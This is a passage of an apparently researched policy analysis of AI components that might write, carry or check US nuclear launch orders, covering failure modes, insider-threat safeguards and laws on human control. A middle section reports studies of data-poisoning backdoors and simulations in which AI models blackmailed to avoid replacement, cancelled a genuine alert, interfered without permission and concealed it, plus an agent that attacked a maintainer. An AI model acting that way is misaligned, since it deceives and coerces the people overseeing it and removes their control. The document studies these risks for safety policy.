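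This protection depends on the relay having no keys. Some networks decrypt and re-encrypt messages at intermediate points. A component that did this could replace one valid message with another, so it would have the same power as a generator even if engineers called it a relay.

The position of a learned repair function determines whether authentication can catch its errors. If it works on a damaged message before authentication, it can recover the order, and a bad repair will fail the check. If it works on the text after authentication, a bad repair reaches the crew as part of a verified order. Closer to the weapon, the rule against storing knowledge of the unique signal restricts repair further.

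Even without keys, a relay could contribute to a launch that the President no longer wants. If it delivers a launch order but loses the later cancellation, the crew may carry on without current authority. This is not strictly a false enable, because the order was legitimate, but the consequences could be the same. A relay could also deliver a genuine message long after it was meant to arrive, so the crew needs evidence that an order is current as well as authentic.

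Neuman wanted a human to make sure "the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". Someone who compares the message before and after transmission might notice a change, but authentication already catches most changes. The errors it misses are bad routes and missing messages, and Neuman says an operator could not judge the routes.

A learned relay might also weaken the redundancy that it is supposed to improve. Take four routes that each lose a message one time in ten. If they fail independently and the sender uses them all, the order fails to arrive only one time in 10,000. Now put one learned component in charge of all four, and assume that it fails to send the message at all one time in 1,000. The chance of losing the order becomes

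0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

which is eleven times higher than before, because every route now depends on the same component. These figures are only illustrative. In a real attack, several routes would probably fail together, which would make the fixed arrangement worse than the calculation suggests and the ability to find new routes more valuable. The military could keep most of that value by also sending the order over fixed routes that the learned component does not control. Lin includes this kind of separation among his conditions for less risky uses of AI, since people can then carry on if the AI fails.

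Cyber defence tools can also act as relays. Hruby and Miller think AI may be necessary to protect a modernized, digital NC3 system, and compare it to the spam filters and intrusion detectors that other organizations have used for years. They warn that any such tool also gives attackers a new target, which they could subvert through its algorithms or its data. A tool that can quarantine messages or shut down links could block an order by mistake, just as a spam filter can hide a genuine email, while a tool that only alerts an operator cannot stop an order.

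### Validators

Checking codes does not need machine learning, but a learned validator might help with questions that codes cannot settle, such as whether the person using the key is its rightful holder. The validator needs examples of genuine messages or behaviour for comparison, and the power to accept or reject what it checks.

Lin makes the most specific public proposals, and both concern people rather than messages. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates those who work with nuclear weapons and their command systems for signs such as financial trouble, substance misuse or security violations. Lin suggests AI could sort through the large amount of information involved and flag items for human review. He also suggests AI could help control physical access to weapons by recognizing patterns of behaviour, such as the way someone walks. He presents both as ways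 to strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

The personnel tool sits well upstream of any order, and a person would review whatever it flags. If it misses a warning sign, an unreliable person keeps a sensitive job. The access tool is closer to a validator on the path, because it could admit an impostor or shut out an officer whose injury has changed his gait. Lin does not propose that either tool should judge launch orders, and his condition that AI is less risky when people can compare its output with a clear truth counts against it. He also warns that judging intent is a poor task for AI. Someone can usually check a person's identity, but it may be impossible to establish in the time available whether a President meant to give a particular order.

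A validator would also lack real examples to learn from, because nobody has ever sent a wartime launch order through the present American system. Falcone expects learning systems in NC3 to train largely on wargames, because so little data exists from actual nuclear crises. A validator that learned what normal traffic looks like might reject a genuine order because it was unusual.

The effect of a learned validator depends on how engineers combine it with the code check. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the code check accepts one false order in a billion and rejects one genuine order in 1,000 because of damage in transit. Suppose also that the learned validator accepts one false order in 100 and rejects one genuine order in 100, and that the two checks fail independently.

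| What the order must pass | False orders accepted | Genuine orders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The code check alone | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |
| Both checks | 1 in 100 billion | 1.1% |
| Either check | 1% | 0.001% |

If an order has to pass both checks, the validator can only make false enables less likely and false denies more likely. If passing either check is enough, the validator makes an order more likely to get through but removes almost all the protection the codes provide. Planners might find the second arrangement tempting after an attack, when damaged messages could be common and there would be strong pressure to accept anything that looked genuine.

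The case for requiring both the code check and the validator is strongest when someone misuses genuine codes. The code check accepts all such orders, while the validator in this example would stop 99 per cent of them. But the validator would also reject about one genuine order in 100, roughly the loss that STRATCOM tolerates for connectivity on one of its airborne links.

### Comparing the three roles

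| Role | Access it needs | False enable it can cause | False deny it can cause | What still constrains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The decision and the format, and in some designs control over the codes | An order that nobody gave, or an order for the wrong plan | No order, or one that crews reject | People who release the codes separately, and the crew |
| Relay without keys | The state of the network and control over routes | None by forgery, though losing a cancellation could have the same result | An order withheld, delayed or misrouted | Authentication by the receiver, and routes it does not control |
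| Validator | The message or person, examples to compare against, and the power to accept or reject | A false order or an impostor accepted | A genuine order or officer rejected | The code check, if an order must pass both |

### What is in use in 2026

No public evidence shows a learned component in any of these roles. Lin wrote in 2025 that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command and control were publicly known. Vaddi calls the way each country is integrating AI into its military "a well-kept secret".

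The most recent outside assessment suggests that progress is slow. In June 2026, War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, whether nuclear AI was a priority for the Pentagon. They answered that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for NC3. Their description could fit either a tool that only raises alarms or one that can block traffic, and only the second could stop an order.

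In public, STRATCOM has mostly discussed using AI to help people make decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he gave examples, including processing intelligence, tracking the status of his forces and giving the President options in minutes rather than hours. None of these examples involves carrying or checking an order. He also said STRATCOM did not have, and never would have, an equivalent of the computer in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the American arsenal.

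The command's 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, goes a little further, referring to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", where ML stands for machine learning. That wording is broad enough to include the enabling path, but it also implies that adoption was still some way off. Mishra and Reiner note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI, and conclude that integration is gaining momentum. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's answer, since officials can become more open to an idea without making it a priority. Scharre and Depp's assessment is also the later one, and it addresses the Pentagon's priorities rather than changes in its language.

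Some claims that AI is already in NC3 rest on weak evidence. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the most advanced AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are working with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those projects involve research and model evaluation, which does not show that anyone has connected a model to the systems that carry orders. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link, but acknowledge that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing systems often analyse communications in the NC3 context, but their examples are diplomatic messages and intelligence reports, and much of their supporting material is general introductions to the technology by companies such as IBM.

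AI could also enter the signal path without anyone deciding to put it there. Most NC3 systems serve conventional forces too, and General John Hyten said in 2020 that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of the Pentagon's new command network for conventional forces. Hruby and Miller report that this network is widely expected to use AI to build a picture of the battlefield. If engineers also used AI to route messages, a learned relay that its designers had approved for another purpose might end up carrying nuclear traffic. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a search limited to programmes with "nuclear" in their name could miss it.

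Public sources do not show whether the software that composes US launch messages has any learned parts, whether machine learning already chooses routes on any network that carries them, or whether any tool that defends those networks can block a message without human approval. Even less is public about other countries. Hruby and Miller found little open information about AI in Russian or Chinese nuclear systems, and describe media claims that Russia's Perimeter system uses some AI as unconfirmed.

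## How does a trusted component fail, and do safeguards against human insiders apply to it?

If a learned component wrote, carried or checked launch orders, the people and equipment later in the signal path would treat its output as legitimate. Nuclear security specialists call a person in that position an insider. Some safeguards against insiders limit what anyone in that position can do, and these suit software fairly well, but others depend on the insider being human.

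### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) is guidance on protecting reactors, fuel plants and nuclear material. It does not cover weapons command, but its account of insiders is useful there too. In this guidance, an insider is a person with authorized access to nuclear material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit or assist an unauthorized act. Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access to places, equipment and computer systems; authority to carry out tasks and direct other people; and knowledge of how the facility and its defences work.

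An insider can do harm without having all three. In one of the agency's examples, a headquarters manager with little physical access to a facility has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. A false launch order would work in much the same way, because its sender would not need to go near a weapon.

Insiders need not mean any harm either. The IAEA describes "unwitting" insiders, whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge, such as an employee who clicks on a disguised link. A component with no intentions can therefore fit the concept. Engineers give it access and authority when they connect it to the path, and it acquires knowledge in training. Its authority would range from very little, for a relay without keys, to a great deal, for a generator that can release the codes.

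In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected cases in which organizations failed to stop insiders. They report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of their cases from outside the nuclear industry is the 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, by two of her Sikh bodyguards. She had received death threats after an operation against Sikh separatists, and her security staff responded by adding guards and preparing for an attack from outside. The officer in charge later said they had not foreseen an attempt from inside her house. Strong links have a similar limit because they block signals from every source except the authorized one.

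Bunn and Sagan also warn of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee must be trustworthy. A learned component might gain the same kind of trust after handling routine traffic for years without a mistake. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which safeguards had failed, so their collection is good evidence of how insiders succeed but not of how often they do.

### The two-person rule and reliability screening

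The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. The rule assumes that two people with separate minds are unlikely to make the same mistake, act on the same grudge or have the same breakdown at the same time.

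Screening aims to keep unreliable people out of these pairs. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the screening rules and lists protection against insiders among its purposes. Officials investigate candidates before certifying them and keep observing them afterward. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and must let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records, including records of their lives off duty. After a period without observation, officials can use interviews, drug tests or further record checks to fill the gap.

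This screening assumes that officials can learn something about a person's reliability by observing their conduct, and that a person's life history is a guide to how they will behave. The IAEA also recommends warning staff that deliberate violations will be punished, because the prospect of discipline or prosecution may deter them.

These assumptions can fail for people too. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to cooperate to open the vault. The thieves took hostages from both managers' families and left with £26 million. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, told colleagues and supervisors for years that he approved of suicide bombing, but nobody acted on it, and all his formal evaluations were positive. In 2009 he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. A learned component should therefore be compared with human screening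 as it works in practice.

### Two copies of one model are not two people

Suppose a false order gets through only if two checkers both miss it, and each misses it with probability *p*. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*². If their failures have correlation *r*, the probability becomes

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*).

The extra term comes from the definition of correlation. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, each checker has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation is the amount by which the probability of a joint failure exceeds *p*², divided by that variance. For *p* = 0.001, the formula gives these results.

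| Correlation *r* | Both checkers fail | Risk relative to independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 500,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 9,900 | 101 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which sounds negligible, doubles the risk. At 0.5, whenever one checker fails, the other fails about half the time.

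Two copies of a deterministic network always give the same answer to the same input, so their correlation *r* is 1 and the second copy adds no protection. Engineers could lower the correlation by giving the copies different inputs or adding randomness, but both copies would still share any gaps in the examples they learned from. Two models from different developers should do better, although they could also share errors if they learned from similar data. No public source gives a value of *r* for checkers on the enabling path.

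Human partners are not fully independent either. They receive the same training and read the same message, and the Northern Bank thieves defeated both managers with one method. But two people have different memories and temperaments, so one may become suspicious for a reason that never occurs to the other. A person and a model may also fail for different reasons, provided the person does not simply accept the model's answer.

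Establishing independence takes far more testing than measuring one checker's error rate. With *r* at 0.01, a joint failure would occur about once in 91,000 cases. Engineers would need roughly 270,000 realistic trials without a joint failure to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

The formula also treats failures as random. An adversary who finds an input that causes one copy to fail can send it to the other as well, and both will fail every time. The average value of *p* is then not a useful estimate of the risk.

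### Conduct, history and sanction

A learned component is in one respect easier to observe than any officer, because it has no off-duty activity and engineers can record everything it receives and produces. They can also replay old cases and test it on more messages than a person could read in a lifetime.

A component's record is harder to interpret than an officer's. If an officer starts drinking heavily, a supervisor can draw on experience of people to judge what might happen next. A component's good record on familiar messages is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar one, and examining its internal workings may not help. Lin points out that everything an advanced learned system knows is in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally cannot extract comprehensible rules. He adds that people can recognize bad outputs only if they have some ground truth to compare them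 with. Engineers can create that for exercises by writing both the messages and the correct answers, but the crew would not have those answers in a real crisis.

Past safety reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI may undermine both assumptions. She calls for a new kind of review but does not report any failure in service.

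The rules on life history were plainly written for people. In an instruction, the Department of Defense (2016) reserved nuclear duty positions for military and civilian personnel, with contractors as an exception. The qualifying criteria, reproduced in President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, include US citizenship, a security clearance and a new investigation every five years.

The nearest software equivalent to an officer's personal history is a record of who chose the training data, who trained the component and who has handled it since. This record could be more complete than any officer's biography if the component is a small classifier that the military trained on its own data. Much of the training data for a general-purpose model bought from a company would be text that nobody in the nuclear programme had read.

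Retraining also complicates the comparison with human insiders. An officer remains the same person between investigations, but one update can change every weight in a network. The Department of Defense already requires recertification when a software change could degrade nuclear surety. Reviewers can often see which functions a change to a conventional program affects, but they may have no way to tell whether the difference between two sets of network weights matters.

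A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, a restricted category of Energy Department weapon information, from two-person teams that may have access to a nuclear weapon. Officials can apply this rule because they know who has been given the information. They would find it harder to establish what a neural network had learned from its training data or could infer from it.

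Deterrence through fear of punishment does not straightforwardly apply to an AI component. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if they are likely to be identified, but a component has no career or liberty to lose. Its operators can retrain or remove it after a failure, which corrects the fault but does not deter the next one. However, an adversary cannot bribe a component or coerce it by kidnapping its family.

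Safeguards that do not depend on the insider's motives transfer best to a learned component. The IAEA recommends dividing duties and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. It also recommends giving each user of a computer system only the privileges essential to the job and keeping protected records of access. These measures can all apply to a learned component, but they limit the damage from a failure and do little to prevent one.

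### Four causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a learned validator accepts an order that it should have rejected. There are four quite different ways this could have happened:

- Ordinary error: the message was unlike the examples in training, and the component misjudged it.
- Corruption: someone altered the training data, the trained network or the software around it before it entered service.
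- Manipulation: the component was as its engineers intended, but someone shaped the input to produce the wrong answer.
- An unintended goal: training produced a component that pursues something its operators did not want, and accepting the order served that end.

Downstream equipment receives the same approval whatever caused the failure. Investigators could tell the causes apart only by examining the component's history, inputs and behaviour in other situations, which would take much longer than a launch.

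The Department of Defense uses separate methods to analyse inadvertent and unauthorized launches. Its inadvertent launch analysis covers technical malfunctions, natural events and human errors. Ordinary error by a component would belong there. Its unauthorized launch analysis covers deliberate launches before an order to use the weapons. Corruption and manipulation fit this category because a person intends the result, and one of the department's surety standards expressly covers unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". An unintended goal is harder to place because nobody intends the launch, yet the component may work towards it as consistently as a saboteur would. An analysis that assumes random malfunctions could therefore miss it.

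All four causes of failure can make a component perform better in tests than in service. Ordinary errors are more common in unfamiliar conditions, and a nuclear crisis would be unfamiliar. A corrupted component may behave normally until it receives a particular input. Someone manipulating the input can choose when to do it. A component with an unintended goal might behave differently when its inputs resemble a test.

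Different adversaries would want different failures. A hostile state would probably try to cause a false deny, because it has good reason to make its enemy's legitimate orders fail. It has little reason to make its enemy's missiles launch, since it could well be the target. A false enable would be more attractive to someone outside the conflict or to an insider who wanted a war.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes the term "agentic insider threat" for an AI agent that acts against human intent because of a goal it acquired in training. The survey compares it to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organization's aims and so passes every audit. It concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true by definition, because the term covers only agents that behave correctly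 under evaluation. Evidence is needed to determine whether such agents are common and whether tests would catch a less consistent one.

### What tests and incidents have found

There is good experimental evidence that corruption is possible. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden behaviour in language models by adding malicious documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest learned from over 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the data. However, the planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and subtler behaviour may be harder to plant. An attacker would also still have to get the documents into the training data.

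The best-known evidence on unintended goals comes from simulations that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model working inside a fictional company learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

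Nolan gives 79 per cent as the lowest blackmail rate, but that figure omits models Anthropic excluded from its main results. iAfrica reports that two OpenAI models misinterpreted the prompts, and that one of them, o3, blackmailed in only 9 per cent of runs in an adjusted test. Rates also varied widely in tests of whether models would leak confidential information. The Institute for Law & AI cites 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 99 or 100 per cent for several others.

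Another of Anthropic's scenarios is closer to the enabling path. Each model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unnecessary. Most of the models cancelled a genuine alert that could have saved the life of an executive who planned to replace them. In nuclear terms this would be a false deny, because a component meant to screen out false alarms suppressed a real message. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and said it did not expect anyone to deploy current models that way.

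The blackmail scenario was also artificial. Anthropic said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. *From 8B to Frontier* reports an independent rerun of the scenario on 22 models. Small changes in wording had large effects in an earlier round with seven models, where more permissive instructions raised one small model's blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent. A rate measured in one scenario is therefore not a stable property of the model. This is little reassurance to operators, who could raise the rate by accident when they write the model's instructions.

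*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes this line of research because many studies ask a model to play a role in an elaborate story that seems crafted to encourage unethical behaviour, and then report the behaviour as scheming. It imagines a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. A model that wavered between the two would be doing formally the same thing as many of the models in these studies, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. This is a strong objection to inferring motives or real-world rates from the tests. It matters less for the consequences of a failure, because cancelling an alert has the same effect whatever made the model do it.

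*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in different simulations. It notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one scenario, an AI laboratory goes ahead with an experiment to which the model has supposedly objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In the run described most fully, the model reported success and admitted the change only when the project leader asked precise questions about it. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorized action once in 20 runs. The other ten models never did, although several often intervened openly. On the enabling path, even an open refusal to pass on an order would be a false deny.

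Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they warn against using the failure rates to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated remarks that it might be in a test, so its behaviour may not represent what it would do in service. A model that shows no concealed sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent at the usual level of confidence. Such a result is very little evidence that the model would meet nuclear safety limits, which are often one in a million or lower.

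Lynch and colleagues also mention a case from outside the simulations. A volunteer software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

This incident is better evidence than the simulations in one way, because the target was a real person. But the agent ran on software that gives agents broad permissions and tools, and one case is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

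### What applies to a narrow classifier

Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose agents, which can read documents, plan over many steps, send messages and operate other software. A learned validator could be a far simpler classifier that receives one message, returns "accept" or "reject", and retains nothing between messages. It would have no means of blackmailing anyone or covering up an intervention.

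Such a classifier is still fully subject to ordinary error, particularly because no real wartime orders exist for it to learn from. It can also be corrupted. A small, carefully chosen training set is easier to inspect than most of the internet, but each corrupted example makes up a larger share of it.

Simple components can also be manipulated. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can cause an image classifier to give a confident wrong answer, even if a person sees no difference. An attacker would need some way to influence the classifier's input. If the order also has to pass the code check, deceiving the classifier would not by itself produce a false enable, but it could still block a genuine order.

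An unintended goal, meaning a plan that the component pursues against its operators, is the only cause of failure that mostly doesn't apply to a classifier. A classifier may have learned the wrong rule, such as accepting anything that resembles exercise traffic, but that is better understood as ordinary error. An unintended goal is harder to rule out if engineers build the classifier by adapting a general-purpose model. Restricting its output to two answers would remove most ways of acting on a goal, but the classifier would inherit the larger model's training history, including any corruption in it.

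A learned relay is harder to classify. Suppose engineers train one to choose routes by rewarding it for a low rate of failed deliveries. It might learn to hold back messages that are likely to fail, because unsent messages do not count as failures. It would then be pursuing a goal nobody intended, even though it has no language or general knowledge. Engineers would probably notice this in routine traffic, but they might miss it if it happened only on a badly damaged network, where officials most want such a relay to work.

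## What do laws and pledges on human control require at this point?

Seven nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and the United States has written a version of it into law. A government could comply with nearly all of this wording and still install a learned component that carries or checks launch orders. Most of the texts cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, and some also cover its execution. Of those described below, only an American statute of December 2024 expressly mentions the validation of messages, and it states a policy but doesn't require anyone to act.

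### Section 1638

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with an opinion. Congress expects AI to help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve weapons modelling. It also urges particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

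Congress states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapon systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities", or the principle of "requiring positive human ..." on nuclear use.

The words about validation closely fit the enabling path. A learned validator that accepted false orders would compromise validation, as would a generator that released the codes without an order. But Congress addressed how AI affects the safeguards, not whether AI can be part of them. If a validator worked on top of the ordinary code check, its designers could argue that it complied because it could only make false orders harder to send. Congress did not define "compromise" or "nuclear safeguards" in the section, or settle whether rejecting a genuine order (a false deny) counts as compromising validation.

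The principle of positive human action is easier to satisfy, because a crew takes several positive actions before any launch and would take the same ones in response to a false order that looked genuine. The principle's wording also covers the execution of decisions by the President, and a false order involves no such decision. Officials would probably read the principle more generously, but on a literal reading only the words about validation deal with a false enable.

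A relay without keys faces the fewest restrictions. It neither validates a message nor replaces a human action, and Congress named secure communications among the benefits it hoped for. Losing a genuine order would weaken the President's control over the forces, but it is not obviously a failure to validate the order. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* supports this reading. The advocacy group, which worked with the House and Senate armed services committees on the section, understands it to allow AI in early warning and strategic communications as long as humans keep final authorization. That is useful evidence of what the section's supporters wanted, but the requirement Congress enacted is broader and also covers execution and validation.

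Summaries of the law tend to omit the clause on validation. For example, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of national commitments, quotes the words in section 1638 about human action but cuts those about validation.

### What a statement of policy can enforce

In American statutes, "shall" normally imposes a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. AGORA's summary of section 1638 uses "requires", which is stronger than the enacted text. The section does not name an official to judge whether AI has compromised a safeguard. It sets no test, deadline, reporting duty or penalty, and it does not block any spending. If the Air Force installed a learned validator, the section would not require it to tell Congress, and nobody outside the government would have obvious grounds to sue.

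Congress has not backed Section 1638 with funding restrictions, a stronger tool that it has used or proposed elsewhere. The bill in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have denied federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside "meaningful human control". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) describes a pending measure that would withhold 15 per cent of the Air Force Secretary's travel budget until the Air Force submits a plan for sustaining its Minuteman III missiles.

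A policy in statute still has some force. It stands until Congress changes it, whereas a new administration can replace its predecessor's nuclear policy without a vote. Officials who certify nuclear systems could cite the statute when they reject a design, and members of Congress could cite it when they question a programme or set its budget. They would first have to know that the programme included a learned component.

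### National pledges and the Biden–Xi statement

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, in a joint paper to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. This is the broadest pledge any nuclear power has made. The three governments did not mention validation, but a crew cannot properly execute an order without validating it, so validation would be hard to exclude from these critical actions.

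The laws and pledges don't specify how much human control and involvement each action needs. Choosing a route for a launch order is arguably critical to executing it, so on a strict reading, a person would have to control that choice. This would defeat the purpose of the relay that Major General Neuman proposed, which was to choose routes that no operator could judge. On a looser reading, the officers who send the order and the crew who receive it provide all the required human involvement, and there are no limits on what software can do in between.

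In its October 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The reference to termination matters for a relay because it could deliver a launch order and then fail to deliver the cancellation.

The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing these decisions. The newer wording no longer refers to all critical actions, so a lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new statement as reaffirming the same policy, and there is no public sign that the administration meant to narrow it.

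The phrase "human in the loop" does little to settle what is required. The Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012 under which a human is in the loop if a weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorize an attack on them. This definition suits a weapon that can search for targets, but it is a poor fit for equipment that handles messages, and a missile crew does not choose its targets anyway.

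For the enabling path, a more useful definition of "human in the loop" is that a person must take a positive action before a system's output has any effect. Under this definition, a validator that automatically discards an order has no human in the loop, even if a crew must act before any launch, and the pledges do not address this case. Meeting the American commitment would then require a person to confirm the validator's rejections as well as its approvals.

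In its June 2022 strategy on AI in defence, Britain pledged that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons will continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in those systems. Political control most naturally means that elected leaders decide whether to use the weapons, and an AI relay or validator need not affect that.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out execution and validation. This wording would be compatible with a learned relay, a learned validator, and even a generator that drafted the order after a human had decided.

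Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says the two presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. This goes beyond what the presidents said, though it would be a better rule for the enabling path. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call China's agreement a valuable first step and say much work remains.

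China's white paper of November 2025 went further in one respect. It called for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". A launch that no leader ordered would be unauthorized, so this aim covers a false enable, but the passage does not describe how China would prevent one.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use them and has endorsed a 2024 international document that repeats the language about informing and executing. Russia's report to the 2026 review conference assigns human involvement and judgement "a decisive role" in the nuclear field. The Arms Control Association's survey has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

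The table compares these texts with the Senate committee's proposal for fiscal 2027. The last column shows what the wording would allow, not what any government plans to do.

| Text | Decision | Execution | Validation of messages | Room for an AI relay or validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (US, 2024) | Assumes that the President decides | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes, if it does not compromise safeguards |
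| US, British and French paper (2022) | Yes | Yes | By implication | Yes, with human control and involvement |
| US report (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | By implication | Yes, with a human in the loop |
| British AI strategy (2022) | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese white paper (2025) | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes, if weapons stay under human control |
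| Indian statement (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Senate committee's bill (2026, not law) | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the component itself decides to launch |

### The defence acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress included nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) singles out five as especially important, none of which is specific to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, cites section 1638 as Congress's position and mentions no later statute. The 2026 act is therefore unlikely to contain a major rule on nuclear AI, although both sources could have left out a minor provision.

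Some of its general rules might still apply to the enabling path. One requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering, and to apply the resulting practices to its contractors. Another requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons.

A third requires a standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028, but defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year. A learned component that served a few command posts could fall below that threshold. Basumallik and colleagues say more generally that some of the most powerful and consequential systems might have few users, and they suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess those.

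They also doubt how strictly the Pentagon will apply the security framework. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo set policy for the whole department and does not show how nuclear certifiers would treat a learned component. But section 1638 calls for care without requiring any particular precaution, so its effect depends heavily on the attitude of the officials who apply it.

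In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As a prohibition, it would bind the Pentagon in a way that section 1638 does not. It would also rule out the automated retaliation system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

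A requirement for human control would not prohibit an AI relay. Whether it prohibited an AI validator would depend on what happened after the validator accepted an order. If a crew saw the result and then acted, people would still initiate the launch. If acceptance triggered the launch directly, the validator would in effect have made the decision.

Press accounts can make the ban look wider. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill "essentially bans" using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which could include a relay that helps to launch one without deciding anything. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary of a separate bill from Senator Slotkin's office, is similarly ambiguous. It describes a ban on AI in "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", which could cover a learned relay that carries a launch order.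 But its stated reason, that the decision to launch should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, would not apply to the relay.

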